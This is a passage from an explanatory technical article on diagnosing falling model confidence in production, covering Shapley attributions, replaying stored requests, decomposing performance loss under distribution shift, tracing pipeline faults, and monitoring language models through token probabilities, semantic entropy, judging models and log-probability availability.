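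For street scenes, *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) recommends cutting out individual objects and comparing, for example, cars with cars. A whole scene contains so many objects that a caption may leave out the one that changed.

The same approach works for text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed each document through a language model and recorded which of about 61,500 concepts appeared. They then subtracted each concept's frequency in one set of documents from its frequency in another. They tested the method on sets with known differences, giving it 1 point for finding the difference and 0.5 for finding something related. It averaged 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for changes of tone. Having a language model compare the documents directly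 cost two to eight times as much.

Subtle differences are harder to identify. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares the answers of two versions of Google's Gemini. The differences suggested by a language model had an average accuracy of 63%, and those suggested by a sparse autoencoder averaged 72%. Individual suggestions ranged from entirely wrong to entirely right.

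### Why a single request has low confidence

An operator can compare a low-confidence request with the training examples whose embeddings are closest to it. The result suggests what to check next:

| Nearest training examples | Likely reason for low confidence |
|---|---|
| Unusually far away | The request is unlike anything in the training data |
| Close, with different labels | The request is ambiguous, or people labelled such cases inconsistently |
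| Close, with the same label | The model, the serving system or the stored input may have changed |

The shop's job application would probably have no close neighbours, while the refund request for a broken parcel would have neighbours in both the billing and returns folders. The shop can decide what counts as "unusually far" by looking at the same distances for its reference messages. The comparison can fail if the embedding leaves out whatever makes a request unusual. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) instead groups errors by the training examples that most influenced the model's predictions.

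Shapley values divide the difference between one output and the average output among the input's features. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the shop's average confidence is 0.88, but a Spanish message from the mobile app gets only 0.40. The calculation needs the average confidence for each set of known features:

| What is known about the message | Average confidence |
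|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| It came from the mobile app | 0.80 |
| It is in Spanish | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.40 |

The effect of each feature depends on the order in which it becomes known. "Mobile" lowers confidence by 0.08 if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes after "Spanish". A Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

mobile: ½ × (0.80 − 0.88) + ½ × (0.40 − 0.70) = −0.19

Spanish: ½ × (0.70 − 0.88) + ½ × (0.40 − 0.80) = −0.29.

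The values add up to −0.48, the full difference between 0.40 and 0.88. The same averaging would remove the earlier need to choose a baseline, attributing 0.04 of the fall to the traffic mix and 0.06 to mobile. With 20 features there are more than a million sets of known features, so programs usually estimate the values.

Standard software attributes the prediction, such as the probability of fraud, to the model's input features. If a feature raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.50, it contributes +0.40 to the prediction but lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.50. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) therefore attributes entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to the features instead. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) likewise stresses that the choice of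 quantity to attribute determines which question is answered.

### When Shapley values mislead

A Shapley value can change sign when only the comparison data change. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that computes x₁ − x₂², with x₂ = 4 and the two features independent. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of x₂² in the comparison data minus 16. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in those data, the average is 13 and the value is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the value is +12. Raising x₂ slightly from 4 would lower the output in both cases. An operator who changes the comparison data can therefore get the opposite explanation for the same request.

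Correlated features cause another problem, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists among the known weaknesses of Shapley values. Suppose a model doesn't use a message's language, and its confidence is 0.60 on mobile messages and 0.90 on web messages. Half of all messages are mobile and in Spanish, and the other half are web and in English. The average confidence on Spanish messages is then also 0.60, because they are all mobile. For these messages, the calculation attributes −0.075 to each feature, so language wrongly gets half of the fall from the overall average of 0.75.

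A variant described in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) fills in unknown features from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. It would correctly give −0.15 to mobile and nothing to language. But it runs the model on English mobile messages, which never occur, and the model's output on them may be meaningless. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the usual choice of averages can produce misleading scores and proposes replacing it with one based on logic.

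The shop can check an explanation by changing the suspected feature and running the message again. If translating the Spanish message into English raises the model's confidence from 0.40 to 0.80, language affects its confidence on that message. If confidence stays at 0.40, language alone doesn't explain the low score. The test requires the full message and the model version that handled it, so a fingerprint of the message would not be enough.

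## What caused the change in the data?

By searching through slices, the shop may find that confidence fell mostly on mobile messages, but the cause could still be new customers, a fault in the app or a new version of the model. The shop can narrow this down quickly with the replay test described earlier, which resends stored requests. If the model's confidence on these requests no longer matches the log, the model or the serving system has changed; otherwise, the data have probably changed.

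### Replaying stored requests

An operator who still has the old system can replay requests in both directions. Suppose the shop does this for its fall from 0.91 to 0.74:

| Requests | Old system | Current system |
|---|---|---|
| Good week in March | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Past hour | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The current system lowers average confidence by 0.06 on both sets of requests, and the new requests lower it by 0.11 on both systems. Replaying only the March messages can miss a faulty update. If the new model has lower confidence on Spanish messages but hardly anyone wrote in Spanish in March, its confidences on the March messages will still match the old model's.

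A replay needs few messages because it compares each message's new confidence with its original one. If confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2 across messages, the difference between the averages of two separate sets of 200 messages has a standard error of 0.02. If a replay randomly changes each message's confidence by about 0.01, the average change over 200 messages has a standard error of 0.0007.

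A replay that starts from the values that reached the model doesn't test the data pipeline, so a match doesn't rule out a fault there. On the bank Nubank's engineering blog, Almeida recommends testing the pipeline by logging the features behind every live prediction, then generating them again with the code that prepares training data. This code has to rebuild the data as they stood at the time of the prediction. Otherwise, a click that reached the database an hour later will look like an error in the live pipeline.

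Retraining makes the comparison harder because the new model has also learned from different data. *TRACE* (2026) compares the old and new models on the original data and splits the change in error into contributions from the data shift, the difference between the models and how well each model generalises. A large contribution from the difference between the models suggests unstable fine-tuning.

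### When outputs are random

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different replies with different average confidences, even if nothing has changed. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, removes most of this variation. Small differences remain because rounding errors can depend on the hardware and on which other requests share the batch.

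*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an operator has to record for an exact replay, including the versions of the model, tokenizer and drivers, the state of the cache, and the order of requests. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee identical outputs, so the operator needs to set a tolerance for differences between the original and replayed outputs.

One way to set a tolerance, from *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), uses the first token where the replay departs from the original reply. With q for the probabilities in the replay, the check calculates

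Δ = ln q(replayed token) − ln q(original token).

If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, Δ is 0.02, and rounding could easily have changed which one was chosen. If the original token has a probability of 0.001 in the replay, Δ is 6.0, which suggests a real fault.

Other methods collect evidence over many tokens or requests. *DiFR* (2025) compares a model's output with that of a trusted copy run on the same seed. With 300 tokens, it can almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version that stores its numbers in 4 bits to save memory. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) averages log probabilities over repeated requests and detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. To see how much average confidence varies by chance, an operator can replay the same requests twice on the current system.

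### Harder cases, changed outcomes and unfamiliar cases

If the replay points to the data, the operator still needs to know which change did the damage. Between 2022 and 2024, three groups of researchers developed ways to divide a loss of performance among its causes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduced distribution shift decomposition, or DISDE, which divides the loss into three parts:

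1. Difficult cases that the model already knew have become more common.
2. The relation between inputs and correct answers has changed.
3. The model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the old data.

The old and new relations can only be compared on inputs that occur in both datasets. DISDE therefore constructs a shared mix S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. With p(x) and q(x) for how often input x occurs in the old and new data,

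s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Suppose the insurer starts to accept claims by post, and the labels show these error rates:

| Channel | Old share | New share | Shared mix | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 80% | 40% | 67% | 8% | 8% |
| App | 20% | 40% | 33% | 18% | 24% |
| Post | 0% | 20% | 0% | | 36% |

The overall error rate rose from 10.0% to 20.0%. The shared mix's error rate is 11.3% at the old rates and 13.3% at the new ones. DISDE therefore attributes 1.3 percentage points of the rise to harder familiar claims, 2.0 to changed outcomes and 6.7 to unfamiliar claims. About 2.1 of those 6.7 points actually come from the app, whose share of the new claims is larger than its share of the shared mix. Cai and colleagues warn that the split between the two input-related parts is somewhat arbitrary.

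Real inputs rarely fall into three clear groups, so DISDE trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. With equal numbers of each, it weights each case by the classifier's probability that the case came from the other period. A postal claim gets a weight near zero because the classifier gives it almost no chance of being old. The method needs labels from both periods, but fewer than training another model would require.

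Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that predict from census data whether someone has a job. A model trained on West Virginia data that left out education was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Using DISDE, they attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

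They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on all ages. DISDE attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar cases, and adding people of all ages to the training data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included all ages but overrepresented young people, DISDE attributed a larger part of the loss to familiar cases becoming harder. Giving older people more weight in the existing data then raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

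An operator without labels could apply the same formula to confidence. The second part would be zero, because concept shift alone doesn't change confidence. The other two parts would show how much of the drop in confidence came from familiar inputs and how much from unfamiliar ones.

An average loss can also hide a subgroup with a much larger loss than the rest. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore looks for subgroups with a large loss and then for the variables that explain it. An expert has to choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting.

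### Attribution over a causal graph

DISDE treats all the inputs as one block. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the loss more finely, using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, a simple graph might have age affecting a patient's measurements, and both affecting survival:

P(age, measurements, death) = P(age) × P(measurements | age) × P(death | age, measurements).

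Each of the three factors can take its old or new form, which makes eight combinations. The method estimates the model's error under each combination by reweighting old cases, then calculates a Shapley value for each factor. A factor that hasn't changed gets a value of zero.

The causal graph has to come from outside knowledge. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Y as φX. If X causes Y and the mean of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂, the model's average squared error rises by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²). If instead Y causes X and the mean of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂, the error rises by the same amount. In general, no calculation on the observed data can establish whether X or Y caused the increase.

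In a test on real patient records, the researchers trained a model on four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew age should matter. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data cut the drop in performance by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the small Southern sample, alone or merged with the original data.

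The method attributed most of the loss on tissue slides from five hospitals to differences in the images, and little to differences in how the images relate to diagnoses. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a similar method to separate the effect of a new scanner from the effect of new rules for marking up scans.

The method assumes that the graph is correct, that someone has measured every variable in it, and that the old data contain every kind of case in the new data. It also needs labels from both periods. These requirements are hard to meet in the first hours after an alarm.

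### Explanations without new labels

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, avoid the need for a graph and new labels by pairing each new request with an old one. They use optimal transport, the method behind the linked batches described earlier. With c(x, x′) for the cost of matching old request x to new request x′, usually the squared distance, and π(x, x′) for the share of all requests matched in this way, it minimises

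Σ c(x, x′) × π(x, x′)

subject to every request being fully matched. Suppose two subscribers to a music service used to listen for 20 and 2 hours a week, and two recent ones listen for 18 and 0. Matching 20 with 18 and 2 with 0 costs 4 + 4 = 8. The other way round costs 400 + 256 = 656, so optimal transport chooses the first.

Explanatory performance estimation then gives each new request the label of its old partner. To find out which features did the damage, it returns some of them to the partner's values, runs the model again and calculates Shapley values from the changes in the penalty. A second version uses entropy instead of the penalty and needs no labels at all, so it explains a loss of confidence directly. For example, suppose a subscriber's activity and age both differ from the partner's:

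| Features with their new values | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Activity | 0.50 |
| Age | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.65 |

The Shapley values attribute 0.35 of the 0.45 rise in entropy to activity and 0.10 to age.

The researchers tested both versions on four sets of images with eight kinds of corruption, such as fog and specks on the lens. They restored parts of the images and measured how closely the attributions matched the resulting change in penalty. The correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.82 for the version with borrowed labels and from 0.01 to 0.77 for the entropy version. The entropy version's correlation was weakest for changes that affect the whole image, such as fog.

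The results on tabular data were much weaker. When a quarter of the values in one column were missing, the correlation for the version with borrowed labels was 0.12 or less in seven of eight tests. Rival methods usually did worse, but these explanations are still too unreliable for an operator to use when deciding what to repair.

Borrowed labels are right only if the shift doesn't change the correct answers. Decker and colleagues prove that if the shift changes the probability of any set of answers by at most ε for matched requests, the estimated penalty is wrong by at most 2ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dirt on a camera lens doesn't change the correct answers, because a photographed 4 is still a 4, but a change in customers' habits might.

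A more recent method, *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), explains a change in a model's average output by changes in the sizes of subgroups. It sorts requests with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, and attributes the change in output to changes in how often each answer is yes. Bewley and colleagues note that the method also works for the average of any other single number, which would include confidence.

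For the shop's mobile problem, the tree might first separate messages sent from the mobile app from the rest, then divide the mobile messages by whether they came from the new version. The change still divides into 0.04 for the growth in mobile traffic and 0.06 for the fall within mobile, but the tree traces the second part to the spread of the new version. On 250 shifts between American states and years, the method left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average.

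### The same fall in activity from two causes

A column of zeros can mean that customers have stopped using a service or that the pipeline has lost their records. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with data from a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will not renew.

If subscribers listen less, more of them will leave. But recorded activity can also fall because of an error in the join, the step that looks up each subscriber's listening records in another table. When the identifiers don't match, the pipeline fills in zeros, although these subscribers listen as much as before and are no more likely to leave.

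An invented example with 1,000 subscribers shows why this matters. Suppose 60% of subscribers with no activity leave, compared with 4% of the others. The model predicts that everyone with zero activity will leave, with confidence 0.60, and that everyone else will stay, with confidence 0.96. Then the number with zero recorded activity rises from 100 to 550:

| | Before | People listen less | The join fails for half |
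|---|---|---|---|
| Zero recorded activity | 100 | 550 | 550 |
| Subscribers who leave | 96 | 348 | 96 |
| Average confidence | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Average confidence falls by the same amount in both cases, but accuracy falls much further when the join fails. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to old cases of the kinds that have become common, estimates an accuracy of 0.76 both times because it treats every zero as an inactive subscriber. Optimal transport estimates 0.51 both times because it carries over the old labels.

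Leest and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. They simulated a change in behaviour by adding more low-activity users, and a failed join by setting activity to zero for a random half of the rows. The average errors in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
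| The join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the cause it assumes and badly for the other. When both causes were present, assuming that performance hadn't changed would have worked better than using these methods.

### Reproducing the change on labelled data

The remedy that Leest and colleagues propose is to recreate both kinds of change on old data with known labels, run the model on the result and count its errors. This requires a record of what the pipeline did to each request. They cover six common faults:

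| Fault | What the system must record | How to reproduce it on old data |
|---|---|---|
| A field is missing more often | Whether the field was missing | Delete it at the new rate and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does |
| A join fails | Whether each join succeeded | Delete all the columns from that table together |
| A summary is out of date | The age of the summary | Substitute an older summary |
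| Recent events arrive late | The length of the delay | Leave out the latest events and recalculate |
| A conversion rule changes | The rule's inputs and outputs | Apply the new relation to the old inputs |
| Several calculations change together | The version used for each request | Assign versions at the new rate and recalculate |

The method reweights the old cases to reproduce the change in the population, using only columns that the faults haven't touched. It can also use an affected column for the requests that the fault didn't affect. In the invented example, if the join fails at random, the subscribers whose join succeeded still represent all subscribers. If 10% of them have no activity, as before, subscribers' habits haven't changed and the extra zeros come from the fault.

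The same tests estimate how much a repair would help:

gain = performance with this fault repaired − performance now.

Both terms use the current population and leave all the other faults in place. In the invented example, repairing the join raises accuracy from 0.51 to 0.92, a gain of 0.41. If more than half of the subscribers had also really stopped listening, the same repair would raise accuracy only from 0.56 to 0.76, because many of the zeros would be correct and there would be less to repair. In that case, a test on the old population would overestimate the gain by a factor of two.

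### How accurate the estimates were

Leest and colleagues added simulated faults to 15 real datasets whose populations also differed between the old and new data. They tested linear models, decision-tree ensembles and neural networks. Some of the average errors in estimated F1, in points out of 100, were:

| Data and fault | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Both changes reproduced |
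|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets, missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Music subscriptions, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Music subscriptions, late data | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Music subscriptions, changed calculations | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Loans, missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimate, though not for F1 on the loan data. Its errors of seven or eight points on the music data were still large. The estimates of how much a repair would improve performance were more accurate. For missing values in the music data, the average error in F1 was 1.6 points, compared with 2.4 when the researchers ignored the change in population and 3.3 when they assumed the repair would have no effect. Accounting for the change in population reduced the average error for every dataset, type of fault and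 performance measure.

In these tests, the researchers specified which faults were present. They also tried four faults at once and specified only some of them. Once at least one was specified, the method estimated current performance better than importance weighting did on every dataset and measure, and its estimates improved as more faults were specified.

The reweighting assumes that subscribers who look the same in the unaffected columns otherwise behave as before. If the activity data are out of date and people of every age and country have started to listen less, the reweighting can't reproduce the change. In a twelve-week simulation with the music data, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown.

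The study used only simulated faults, tabular data and fairly simple pipelines. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works on real incidents, where an operator may identify the wrong fault or lack the necessary records.

### Tracing a fault through the pipeline

The records that the method needs are part of data lineage, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines as the record of a data element's sources, transformations and destinations. Engineers can draw it as a graph, with an arrow from each table to everything that other steps calculate from it. For the shop's weekly activity feature, the path might be:

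clicks → cleaned clicks → daily totals → weekly activity → model.

If weekly activity suddenly drops to zero for half of the customers, an engineer traces the data back through the pipeline and compares each table's row count, share of missing values and last update time with those from before the drop. If the cleaned clicks look normal but the daily totals don't, the fault is in the step between them. The engineer can then check whether someone changed that step's code or settings, or whether its last run failed. If even the raw clicks have fallen, the cause is either the app that records them or a change in customers' behaviour.

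*In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a tool that tracks individual records through each data preparation step and can infer the history of a single cell. An engineer could use such a tool to trace one low-confidence request back to the step that altered its values.

Pipeline faults are common. In the focus groups by Leest and colleagues, data faults were the dominant kind of failure in six of seven sessions. Teams in only two sessions had lineage graphs. One of these teams noticed a drop in the number of samples, checked each filter in the graph and quickly found the one responsible. A team without a graph spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting at the start of its pipeline. Another team took months to notice that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data.

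Most teams store versions of their code and settings, but their tools don't link these records to alerts, so an engineer has to compare the times of changes and alerts by hand. Comparing slices of the data can offer an early clue to the cause. In one incident, predictions got worse in every customer group, though in different ways, because a system that supplied the data had an outage. A national holiday would more likely have affected only one country.

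### Why the size of a shift doesn't show its effect

A small change in a column can do a lot of harm if the model relies on that column and many cases are close to the decision boundary, while a large change does no harm if the model hardly uses the column or can get the same information from another. Distances such as the stability index measure only the size of the change, so they can't be used to separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

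Leest and colleagues simulated twelve weeks of a pipeline in which five faults were present at various times. In week 6, the join with the subscribers' profiles failed for a substantial share of requests, but repairing it would have achieved little. The most valuable repair that week was to a table that translated payment codes into payment types. In week 9, the most valuable repair was to a calculation that used the wrong unit of money. The method identified this repair but underestimated its benefit. Without the adjustment for the population, it estimated that the repair would make the model slightly worse.

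Repairing a fault can lower some measures of performance. In week 12, the activity data were increasingly out of date, but restoring them would have lowered F1. The model would have made fewer false predictions that someone would leave, but it would have missed more of the people who left.

One team in the focus groups sent alerts only when two signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in a column and the distribution of the model's predictions. This filters out many faults that don't affect the model, but it doesn't show whether the changed predictions are wrong.

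## How are language models monitored?

A classifier calculates one row of probabilities for each request, but a language model calculates one row for every token it writes. If the shop replaced its classifier with a language model that answers customers directly, a 200-token reply would have 200 rows of probabilities, none of which would give the probability that the reply is correct. Operators can combine the token probabilities into one number, compare several replies to the same message, ask the model how sure it is, or have a second model grade the reply.

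### Token probabilities and entropy

The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Programs add log probabilities instead, because a product of hundreds of small numbers becomes too small for a computer to store. If a reply has four tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.50, their logarithms add up to −1.07, so the reply has a probability of 0.34.

This number mostly reflects length. A reply of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of only 0.006. Operators therefore usually average the log probabilities of the T tokens before converting back:

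confidence = exp((ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T).

That gives 0.76 for the short reply and 0.95 for the long one. But an average can hide a low probability on the token that matters. Suppose the model tells a customer "You can return it within 30 days", with a probability of 0.40 for "30" and 0.99 for each of seven other tokens. The average is still 0.88. The lowest token probability would show the uncertainty about "30", but it is also low when the probability is just split between "Hello" and "Hi".

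Operators can also calculate the entropy at each token of a reply. *LogitScope* (Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca, 2026) suggests monitoring the averages of entropy and similar measures for sudden shifts. Reversing the word order of the opening of the US Declaration of Independence raised a small model's average entropy on the text from 1.70 to 6.33 and lowered its average token probability from 0.55 to 0.09. A pipeline fault that scrambled the shop's messages should therefore be easy to detect, though most faults are less extreme.

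Their tool also calculates varentropy, the variance of −ln p over the possible tokens. Ahmed and colleagues interpret high entropy with high varentropy as a sign that the model is divided between distinct alternatives. But by their formula, an even split between two tokens has a varentropy of zero. If one token has a probability of 0.90 and the rest is spread evenly over 40 others, the entropy is the same, 0.69 nats, but the varentropy is 3.1. High varentropy is therefore better evidence of one likely token and many unlikely ones.

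### Semantic entropy and stated confidence

Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. "You have two weeks" and "Returns close after 14 days" mean the same, but they compete for probability. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures uncertainty about the meaning instead. The operator generates several replies to the same message, groups those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Two replies belong together if each implies the other, which a smaller language model can check. If six of ten replies give customers 14 days, three give 30 days and one refuses returns, the semantic entropy is

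−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats.

If all ten give 14 days in different words, it is zero.

A simpler measure is agreement, the share of extra replies that match the first one. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) compared agreement with token probabilities and with stated confidence, a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. They tested nine reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on maths problems and general questions. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

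| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, whole reply | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Average token probability, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Agreement with 100 extra replies | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Agreement was clearly the best of the four measures, but it requires 100 extra replies per question and fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Stated confidence was poor even though the researchers chose the best of ten ways to ask for it, and it needed another full reply. All four measures had larger calibration errors on general questions than on maths. For stated confidence, the error was 0.401 on general questions and 0.135 on maths.

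Zollo and colleagues found a way to use agreement that generates fewer replies. Suppose the shop takes 500 old messages and generates two replies to each. Each pair gives only a yes or no, but the average over many pairs estimates how often the model agrees with itself. If the pairs agree 70% of the time when the first reply has a token probability of about 0.90, the shop can generate just one reply to each new message and treat a token probability of 0.90 as 0.70.

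This correction cut the calibration error from 0.197 to 0.069 without any labels. It barely changed the ranking score, because it converts the old confidences without adding information about individual replies. It also depends on stable data, like the calibration methods described earlier. When the researchers fitted it on one set of maths problems and used it on another, the error was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for uncorrected token probabilities. A version that learns from the model's internal state had a lower error, 0.095.

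### Judging models

A judging model is a language model that grades another model's replies, for example from 1 to 10. It can assess qualities such as tone or helpfulness, which have no single correct answer. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) describes judging as the standard way to monitor replies in production. But the cost of judging grows with traffic, so operators usually judge only a small share of replies.

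Judges have biases too. A widely used set of grading instructions tends to reward longer replies, so grades could rise after an update that only makes the model wordier. Grades can also fall because the provider updated the judge. The shop can check for this by having the judge regrade stored replies.

| Signal | Extra work for each reply checked | What the service must return |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Log probabilities of the chosen tokens |
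| Entropy along the reply | Almost none | Log probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each step |
| Semantic entropy or agreement | Several more replies and a comparison of their meanings | Text |
| Stated confidence | Up to one more reply | Text |
| Judging model | One call to the judge | Text |

The shop can estimate a daily average by applying the expensive methods to a random sample of replies. A few hundred replies are enough to detect a large fall in that average, but only a handful of them will be replies to a small group of messages, such as Spanish messages from the mobile app.

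### Which services return log probabilities in late 2026

The cheapest signals are unavailable for many leading models:

| Model | Log probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Google's Gemini 3 models | No |
| Anthropic's Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Open-weight models on the operator's own machines | Yes |

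According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave log probabilities out of any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning. A reply in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Google added log probabilities to Gemini but later removed them from its Gemini 3 models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature on Google's cloud service in July 2025. A customer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for log probabilities had begun to fail from one day to the next. When J_Kvt asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intended.

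Anthropic's interface accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. The Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log probability field as always empty. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, says the interface silently ignores most unsupported settings. A company that monitors confidence through log probabilities could therefore lose that monitoring without receiving an error if it switched from an OpenAI model to Claude.

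Even a model that supports log probabilities may not return them. The forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes empty lists of log probabilities whenever the customer required replies in a fixed data format. Missing values should set off their own alarm. A log probability of 0 means a probability of 1, so software that fills the gaps with zeros would record perfect confidence.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give operators the most access, but only if they run the models themselves or find a host that provides that access. In 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. An endpoint is an address where one provider serves one model. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities.

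### Entropy Sentinel

Where log probabilities are available, Entropy Sentinel uses them to estimate a model's accuracy on a slice of requests. At each token it calculates entropy from the 20 likeliest tokens, the most that commercial services usually return. Leaving out the other tokens made little difference. For one model, using the full vocabulary changed the ranking scores of most features by less than 0.01. The method then summarises each reply with 17 features:

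| What they describe | Features |
|---|---|
| Level and spread of entropy | Mean, maximum, standard deviation |
| Distribution of entropy along the reply | 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles |
| Shape of that distribution | Skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (weight of extreme values) |
| Total uncertainty | Sum of entropy over all tokens |
| Probabilities of the chosen tokens | Mean, maximum and sum of −ln p; average and lowest probability; perplexity |

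Perplexity is e raised to the mean of −ln p, so it contains the same information as the mean. The average and lowest probabilities are also redundant with other features.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used so many features because none was reliably best. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS on a set of competition maths problems, the sum of entropy gave a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one 91% of the time. The mean of −ln p did so 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

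A small model, trained on labelled replies, converts each reply's features into a probability that the reply is correct. The researchers mostly used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The estimated accuracy of a slice is the average of these probabilities over its replies.

They tested the method on nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten sets of maths and science questions, from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. A language model marked the answers, and its marks agreed with human judgment in 99% of 1,000 checked cases. In the main test, they trained the random forest on two sets of questions, using ten features of the entropy distribution, and it estimated each language model's accuracy on the other eight. One training pair combined school arithmetic with olympiad problems, and the other used two sets of medium difficulty. The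 table gives the average errors in percentage points and the correlations between estimated and true accuracy.

| Model | Error, easy and hard | Correlation | Error, medium | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 3 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.99 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | 0.98 | 12 | 0.94 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 0.93 | 13 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 0.90 | 17 | 0.84 |
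| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 0.98 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0.98 | 13 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 0.83 | 19 | 0.94 |

With the medium training sets, the accuracy estimates for GPT-OSS ranked the other sets of questions in nearly the right order but were wrong by 19 points on average. An operator could use such estimates to decide which slice to inspect first, but not to report the model's accuracy.

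The choice of training data mattered more than the design of the estimator. Training on school arithmetic and olympiad problems gave the lowest median error across models and settings, at 8.7 points, compared with 25.9 points for the worst pair, which consisted of two very hard sets. A forest trained on few correct answers has little basis for recognising a slice where the model does well, so the shop should label some easy messages as well as difficult ones.

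### Comparison with ATC

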